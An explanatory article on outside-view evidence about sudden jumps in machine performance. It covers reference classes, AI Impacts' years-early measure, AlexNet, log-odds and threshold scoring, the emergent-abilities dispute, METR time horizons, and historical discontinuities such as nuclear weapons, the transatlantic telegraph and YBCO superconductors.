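# Outside-view evidence on sudden jumps in machine performance

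## The three questions and the terms needed to answer them

Machines usually improve at a task gradually, but occasionally they improve a lot at once. Outside-view evidence on these jumps is the historical record of how performance has grown in chess programs, other technologies and tests of artificial intelligence. Forecasters use it to estimate how likely a sudden gain is and how much warning people would have before a machine acquires a new ability. The evidence is "outside" because it comes from how other cases turned out, so a forecaster can use it without understanding the particular machine.

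ARC-AGI-3 is a recent case. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine reasoning, released this test in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and must learn the rules and the aim by acting and watching what happens. The foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish the first time they saw them. At launch, the best score by a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems of its day, was 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

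In March, a forecaster could not have drawn a trend from the test's own record, because it held only a handful of launch scores from a single date. The forecaster would have had to use records from elsewhere, which raises three questions. First, how often does one advance carry performance far above its earlier trend? Second, if that seldom happens, is it enough to extend the recent trend, or does a good forecast need a theory of what drives progress? Third, when an approach has kept improving with no limit in sight, what can anyone infer about how far it will go? An approach here means a family of methods that improves by the same means, such as deep learning with ever more computing power.

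### Outside view and inside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky separated information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people rely on the first and neglect the second. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named these approaches the inside view and the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone taking the inside view forecasts a case from a causal account of its details, while someone taking the outside view picks a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and finds how often the event occurred among them (the base rate).

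Their example is a committee Kahneman sat on that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members each estimated how long the work would still take, and every answer fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the member who knew most about curricula how earlier teams had fared from the same stage. The member recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this all along, yet his own estimate was in the same range as everyone else's. The committee carried on and finished eight years later.

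Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class and then moves toward the intuitive estimate, but only as far as intuitive estimates have earned by their past accuracy:

forecast = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between earlier estimates and outcomes. Suppose the committee's intuitive estimate was two years, teams that finished took eight years on average, and r is 0.3 (a figure chosen for illustration). The forecast is then 8 + 0.3 × (2 − 8), or 6.2 years, if the team finishes, with a 40% chance that it never does.

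Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic, because every case belongs to many classes, and they can give very different answers. ARC-AGI-3 had two predecessors, both made up of static grid puzzles. On the original test, ARC-AGI-1, the winning score in open competitions rose from about 20% in 2020 to 53.5% in 2024, or some 8 points a year. At that rate, a system starting at 0.5% would reach 70% in about 2034. On ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, the winner of that year's competition scored 24%. A rate of 24 points a year gives a forecast of early 2029. Leading AI tests in general often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. This wider class gives a forecast of March 2028 or sooner,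 the only one of the three that fits what happened.

In March each choice of reference class had a drawback, although the right one is easy to pick in December. The competition entries were small systems (the 2025 winner used a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so their scores probably understated what the largest companies could do. The older tests may not have belonged in the class, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had announced ARC-AGI-3 as the first major change of format since 2019. The widest class had the most members, but they had the least in common with the case being forecast. Narrowing the class until every member closely resembles the case may leave only two or three, which is too few for a good base rate.

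The inside view was no more reliable. Before the launch, the test's designers reasoned that machines would struggle because even a system that solved a game would probably need far more exploratory moves than a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* records both this expectation and its failure. Once GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, also contained a causal argument that looks better in hindsight. It observes that current reasoning models can automate any domain that their training covers well and that gives exact feedback on correctness, as a game with a definite winning condition does. The usual complaint against the inside view is that details can support a forecast in either direction. Whether forecasters should sometimes trust it anyway is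 still disputed, and the answer depends on whether the causes of progress have changed.

### Jumps and changes of pace

People use "sudden progress" for two things. A jump is a one-off gain far above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. A change of pace is a lasting change in the trend's slope, and it can happen without a jump. The invented scores below show one of each. Both series follow the old trend of 2 points a year until year 4.

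| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Change of pace | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |

In the jump series, the score reaches 26 in year 5 instead of year 9, when the old trend would have reached it. This four-year lead then stays constant because progress returns to 2 points a year. In the other series, no single year stands out, but the lead over the old trend grows from one year in year 5 to five years in year 9. Both series are at 32 in year 8, so an observer who checks only in years 4 and 8 cannot tell which one happened.

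AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on AI, measures jumps in years. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work) calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes a measure substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. Its example is a 2007 gain in computer chess ratings worth a bit over five years. Years work for any measure, so they allow comparisons between chess and other fields that rating points and percentages don't.

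This definition leaves out two cases. The first is a measure that rises from zero. There is no earlier progress to divide by, so the jump comes out as infinitely many years. AI Impacts treats such beginnings separately, since everything that exists had one. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this case because its launch scores were barely above zero, with no trend before them. The second is growth that keeps speeding up, as it might if AI systems took over the work of improving AI systems. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so no step would count as a jump, although the difference might not matter to people living through it.

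Jumps matter because they reduce warning time. Suppose that in the table a machine becomes dangerous at a score of 26, and that someone in year 4 is planning for it. Under the old trend, the planner has five years. Under the change of pace, the planner has about two and a half, but can revise the plan in year 5, when the steeper slope is visible. With the jump, the planner has one year, and there is no sign of the jump in the scores up to year 4. AI Impacts connects large jumps with one party gaining a decisive advantage over all others, and argues that how much anyone should plan for such an outcome depends on how likely a jump is. Sarma and colleagues conclude that if very powerful systems could arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments are too slow, and governments need monitoring that can detect a break in a trend as well as project the trend forward.

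### What forecasters measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The choice of rule can change a score substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, the score for each level is the square of the human move count divided by the machine's, so a system that takes 20 moves where a person needs 10 earns 25% rather than 50%. A score also depends on the software that runs the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a threefold gain for an unchanged model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after engineers let it retain its reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

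The frontier record is the best score any system has achieved up to a given date, so it can never fall. Most trend charts in this field plot it. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, the record was 81.2% in early December 2026. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held it, not GPT-6.2 Astra.

Single benchmarks make short trends, because systems soon reach the top and the scores stop moving. A capabilities index gets around this by estimating one score from many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI. Its statistical model gives every AI system a capability c and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known results through the formula

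expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many systems have taken overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between values are meaningful. An index can also hide differences that a single test shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, relayed an ECI result that put GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are 11 points apart on ARC-AGI-3.

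The time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. If a model completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any that take a person ten hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter.

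These all measure output, while the usual measure of input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which required about 6 × 10²³ operations.

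A language model trains by predicting the next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that links loss to compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that when developers divide their compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Later fits add a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

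Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few forecasting inputs with predictive value. But it is a regularity in loss, and people care about what a model can do. Predicting a benchmark score or a time horizon from loss takes a second step, and either measure can change very steeply even when loss changes smoothly.

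## Measuring a jump and checking that it is real

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a procedure for measuring jumps in any technology that has a numerical record. The arithmetic is easy, but the choices that come before it are difficult, because a poor choice of scale can make steady improvement look like a jump.

### The years-early formula

The researchers begin by choosing a specific measure. For cotton gins, which take the seeds out of cotton, it could be the weight that one worker gins in a day or the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, and a new machine may be far ahead on one and not on the other. They then collect the best known figure at each date. At every new point they decide what the trend had been until then: when it began, and whether it was a straight line or exponential growth. The past yearly rate is the average progress between the trend's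 first and last points, and the size of the jump is

years early = (new level − last level) / past yearly rate − years since the last point

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed makes the development 95 years early. Because AI Impacts subtracts the elapsed time, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once does not count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

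Using the formula requires choosing a trend, because the data rarely settle which one is right. AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly follow another curve, and leans towards exponential when the choice is unclear. In the example, exponential growth of a third of a percent a year also adds 2 units a year at a level of 600, but the development would then be 81 years early instead of 95. The choice of curve sometimes matters far more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Compared with a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

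A change of pace can also look like a jump at first, and distinguishing the two requires later data. If progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 60 and stays there, the first yearly result on the new trend comes 29 years earlier than expected from the old one. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising point and adopts a faster one after two in a row, so its method records the start of a sharp change of pace as one or two jumps.

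A poor record can also make a jump look large. AI Impacts therefore requires at least two earlier data points and leaves out cases where it suspects that older records are missing. A researcher then judges whether each new point clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, AI Impacts calls the jump robust. For example, one invented record might grow by 2, 2, 2 and 2 units in its last four years, and another by 0, 0, 8 and 0. Both average 2 units a year, so a gain of 24 units in the next year would be 11 years early in either. Only the jump in the steady record would be clearly robust, because the uneven record already had a step a third as large. The judgement is subjective, but it matters because fewer than a quarter of the jumps that AI Impacts found were robust.

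### AlexNet and the choice of scale

AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and people often date the rise of deep learning from that win. Competitors trained programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and its error rate was the share of images for which none of the five was right. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives 25.8% for the best entry of 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet.

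AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump on three scales. The table shows the calculations redone with unrounded figures.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percent | 28.2 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error rate | 4.82 | 4.69 | 4.04 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
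| Images per error (1 / error rate) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts rounds these to 3, 4 and 6 years. It considers the raw error rate the least plausible scale, because that scale treats a drop from 50% to 49% the same as a drop from 2% to 1%, which should be harder. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error counts the same.

The short record is a bigger problem than the scale. The record before AlexNet has only two points, the fewest the method allows, so the past rate depends entirely on the difference between them. If the best 2011 entry had missed 27.0% of the images instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been nearly 8 years early on the raw error rate rather than 3.

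Later winners' scores also affect whether AlexNet's 2012 result counts as a jump. According to the winning scores in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the best error rate fell by 9% of its value in 2011, 36% in 2012, an average of 36% a year over the next two years, and 47% in 2015. Measured this way, AlexNet was the first point on a steeper trend, so "change of pace" describes it better than "jump". Nobody could have known this from the 2012 scores, in which every other team still mislabelled at least a quarter of the images.

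### Scores between 0 and 100%

Most AI benchmarks report the share of tasks that a system completes, which cannot go below 0 or above 100%. Gaining a point near either end usually takes more improvement than gaining one in the middle. Forecasters therefore often convert a score p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of 2.2. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly as much as the 0.81 added by a rise from 10% to 20%. A rise from 10% to 12% is also two percentage points but adds only 0.20.

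The conversion fits the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the log-odds of the expected score equal s(c − d). If a system's capability c rises by the same amount every year, its log-odds on each benchmark also rise by a constant amount, while its percentage scores follow an S-shaped curve. If log-odds start at −4 and rise by 1 a year, the score goes from 1.8% to 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first three scores will expect the fourth about two years later than it arrives, although the rate of improvement has not changed.

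Log-odds need some care at low scores. On a test of 100 tasks, the difference between 2% and 4% is two tasks, which can easily be luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so the forecaster should first work out how far a score has moved from 25% towards 100%. Using log-odds also means assuming which gains are equal. This is fair if the difficulty of the tasks is spread in the way the curve implies, but a benchmark with many tasks of nearly the same difficulty will still show a sudden rise when systems reach that level. For AlexNet, log-odds give a jump of 3.7 years, which is between the results for the raw and the logarithmic error rate.

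### How steady gains produce sudden scores

Some scores rise suddenly because they are threshold scores, which give credit only for a completely correct result. If a task has ten steps that must all be correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Reliability per step | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing ten steps | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
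| Steps completed without error half the time | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 69 |

Reliability per step rises by 19 percentage points across the table, while the ten-step score rises by almost 80. Converting both to log-odds does not remove this difference. When reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90, its log-odds rise by 0.81, while those of the whole task rise by 1.49. The right correction is to take the tenth root of the score, which recovers the reliability per step. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same rule for an answer with any number of parts, and concludes that a jump in such a score is evidence about the metric and the point where the system crossed its threshold.

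The last row of the table comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5 for the number of steps n, which gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(p). The length of task that a system can handle may therefore grow quickly while its accuracy per step, p, rises slowly. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the length by about five. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that shrinking gains in step accuracy are compatible with exponential growth in task length, especially once accuracy passes 80%.

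Both calculations assume that steps are independent and equally reliable. That work also found that language models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes. A model that corrects its errors will do better than pⁿ, while one whose errors cause more errors later will do worse than pⁿ on longer tasks. The formula shows how a smooth gain can produce a sudden jump in the score, but a forecaster still has to check whether that happened in a particular case.

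### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about such cases dates from 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against training compute, performance stays close to random guessing and then rises well above it. Someone who saw only the small models' scores would have no reason to expect the rise.

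"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples of sudden jumps in performance as models were scaled up. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better. Two of the paper's co-authors also went through all 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors, and labelled by hand those that showed such jumps.

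A flat record can mislead an inside-view forecaster. For example, even the largest GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with roughly eight times as much compute as the largest GPT-3, and PaLM scored above chance.

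Wei and colleagues considered whether the scoring rule caused the sudden rise. For six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they compared the usual score with the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved steadily among small models that still scored near chance, so those models were improving in a way the score did not show. But on three tasks requiring written answers, the sudden rise remained when they gave partial credit. It also appeared on many tasks where a model only had to choose an option rather than get a sequence of steps right. They concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

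In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of scoring method explained most of the known cases of sudden jumps. They began from the rule that if a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets L tokens in a row right with a probability of about p to the power L. They then tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers.

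When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. Scoring the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact answers, so some of the earlier zeros had come from tests too small to detect rare successes.

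For BIG-Bench they relied mainly on published scores. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. Two of these, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model rates the right option highest, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, the sudden rises disappeared. They also produced jumps deliberately by changing how they scored image classifiers. Classifiers that improved smoothly with size seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the score required them to classify several images in a row correctly.

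The experiments that rescored identical outputs are the strongest part of this case, because only the metric changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, since if most tasks use a metric, most emergent abilities will appear under it, whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that researchers had many places to look. About 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make 88,000 combinations, and some of these will look like jumps by chance. They concluded that some previously reported abilities were products of the analysis, but allowed that language models might still have others that emerge abruptly.

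A practical objection to this work is that the threshold may be what people care about. A ten-step intrusion into a computer network fails if any step fails, so an attacker whose reliability per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 goes from succeeding about one time in nine to succeeding more than half the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection and adds that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, which would make it much less useful for giving warning than for explaining past jumps. The two positions are compatible, because a smooth metric can give early warning of a sudden change in usefulness, but only if someone picks the right metric in advance and knows what level the task requires.

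### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Researchers have since found sudden changes that better metrics do not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score all began to improve at the same point, when the model's general prediction loss fell below a certain level. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, so whether a continuous metric removes a jump depends on the task and the models.

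Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained many copies of the same small model with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 copies at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. Over most of the range, the share of successful copies rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one copy at each size might see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth line, depending on the seeds.

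The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split. They found the same pattern when they reset the last layer of a 500-million-parameter language model with 80 different seeds and continued training each copy. When a tenth of the new training material came from MMLU, some copies scored near 0% on that exam and the rest scored around 25% or more. The copies near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so part of the apparent sudden gain in knowledge came from learning how to reply. When the model was three times as large, every copy learned the format.

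These results matter for forecasting because developers can seldom afford to train a large model more than once. If a jump between two models came partly from a lucky training run, it is weaker evidence about the next model than a jump that would have appeared in every run, even though the lucky model really has the ability. The forecaster should estimate both the probability that a model of a given size will acquire the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

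Some evidence concerns changes within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous shifts in several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary. A threshold in one score cannot explain shifts in all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that others also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is not yet known which changes in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works inside.

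Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of jumps that are real in this sense, but irregular progress is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores rose predictably as prediction loss fell. On the other 28 (61%), scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or broke upward suddenly. Sudden rises were only one of these patterns, so the 61% is not a rate of jumps. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

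These studies all measure suddenness against model size, training compute or progress through a training run, whereas the years-early formula measures it against calendar time. A small model may acquire a skill abruptly within a few hours of training without putting the frontier record ahead of its trend. The record jumps only if the change falls between one leading system and the next and is large compared with what the old trend would have added in that time.

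### Where time horizons rise easily

METR's time horizons avoid the limits of a percentage score, since task length has no upper bound, but they still have a problem of scale. The usual method assumes that an AI's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the time people need for a task doubles. Under that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 would be as hard as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases.

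Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's data for 26 AIs and 228 software tasks. They used item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the record of who got what right. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They found that difficulty for AIs rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human completion time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3.

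A small gain in ability can therefore move a horizon across that whole band. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ability rises by one unit a year, and that a tenfold longer task is 2 units harder outside the band but only 0.4 units harder inside it. A tenfold rise in the horizon then takes two years outside the band and about five months inside it. The rise inside the band seems to come 1.6 years early, even though ability has grown at a constant rate. Conversely, a forecaster who fitted a trend only to horizons inside the band would expect too much afterwards, and might mistake the return to the usual rate for a slowdown.

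To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared their predictions with those of METR's method in 12 ways, using different scoring rules and task weights. Both of their new models did better on average in all 12 comparisons. Much of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincided, so the flat band provides little evidence about horizons of many hours.

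Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and their own estimates of ability, rescaled to fit the same axis, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. The chart seems to track ability well, and the error lies in reading the axis as minutes within the band. But the longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again or rises steeply beyond that. If horizons rise sharply when someone adds longer tasks, a forecaster should check how difficulty changes with task length before calling it a jump.

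The human times are also somewhat uncertain. METR typically had about four timed attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. A horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and warns that they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model. Comparing an old model's horizon on one set of tasks with a new model's on another can therefore produce a jump that would not appear on either set alone.

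### A checklist for a reported jump

A forecaster who reads that a machine has made a sudden gain can go through these checks before counting it.

- **Scale.** Recalculate the years early on at least two scales on which steady progress is plausible, such as the percentage and the log-odds. If the answers differ widely, give the range. For time horizons, check whether the jump crosses a stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder for AIs.

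- **Length of the series.** Count the earlier points, then remove one at a time and recalculate. A jump that shrinks from 20 years to 5 when one old result goes missing is not robust. AlexNet cannot even take this test, because removing either earlier year leaves no rate to compare with.

- **Test setup.** Make sure that the old and new systems had the same questions, tools, training data and number of attempts. AlexNet's team also submitted entries trained on extra images, which cut the error to 15.3% and would raise the jump on the images-per-error scale from 6 years to 7. The software around a model can matter much more, as when two settings tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3. Even the shape of a trend can change: Lourie and colleagues found that scores on a test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer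 choices.

- **Contamination.** Ask whether the test questions or their answers could have been in the training data. A model that has memorised them may gain many points without becoming more able. The best check is to give the old and new models fresh questions of the same difficulty, written after both had finished training. If the gap between them shrinks sharply, contamination probably produced part of the jump.

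- **Threshold scoring.** Rescore the same outputs with partial credit, or with the probability that the model gave to the right answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them and looking for internal measures that moved before the score did. If the jump disappears under a smoother score, record both results. The smoother score is the better one for extending the trend, while the threshold score may still be the one that determines when the machine becomes useful or dangerous.

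## How often jumps happen: counts from technology and from benchmark records

The fullest count of sudden jumps in technology comes from AI Impacts. Its researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress from friends, readers and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, then looked for numerical records to test them. They finished analyzing 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, book production and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the rates of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

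AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years in these trends, 39 of them longer than a century. Only 14 of those 39 were robust, meaning clear breaks with an established trend. These 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), while 18 trends had no jump of even ten years. Chess ratings and image recognition, the only two AI trends in the collection, were among those 18.

The 14 large robust jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) came from ten events, since one event can break several records. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun (a German artillery piece from the First World War), the first intercontinental missile, and the superconductor YBCO.

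### Three jumps and two smooth trends

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier rate of a fourfold gain per thousand years, that further 2,250-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 years, based on these rounded figures. AI Impacts, using the full record, estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But nuclear weapons weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, so explosive power per dollar may not have jumped at all.

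The telegraph jump also depends on the metric. AI Impacts measured how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. The fastest ships took over a week. In 1858, the first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, which put it 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. A ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month, and its replacement in 1866 was another 1,335 years ahead.

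Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when cold enough. From 1911 onwards, physicists slowly found materials that worked at higher temperatures, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). A material found in 1986 reached about that limit. A year later YBCO, a ceramic containing yttrium, barium and copper, worked at over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so this jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose faster, by 5.7 kelvin a year.

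Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect faster progress after it than before it.

Particle accelerators had no jump of more than ten years on any of three measures, including particle energy. Telecommunications had none either. One telecommunications measure was the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it, which AI Impacts tracked from 1840 to 2015 through telegraph wires, radio and optical fibre. That period includes both transatlantic cables, so the same technology produced an enormous jump on another measure and none on this one.

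### Whether effort makes progress smoother

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how close they come to what people want from a technology. A product feature is a desirable property that isn't the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. A product performance measure comes closer to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. A technical feature is a physical quantity, such as light intensity.

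| Kind of metric | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 0.6 |

Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 features and none of 6 performance measures. If the two were equally prone to large jumps, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the trends are independent, and many overlap; four of them, for example, track the heights of structures. The count of zero for performance measures also depends on excluding two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend. AI Impacts did not count them because it may be missing older records.

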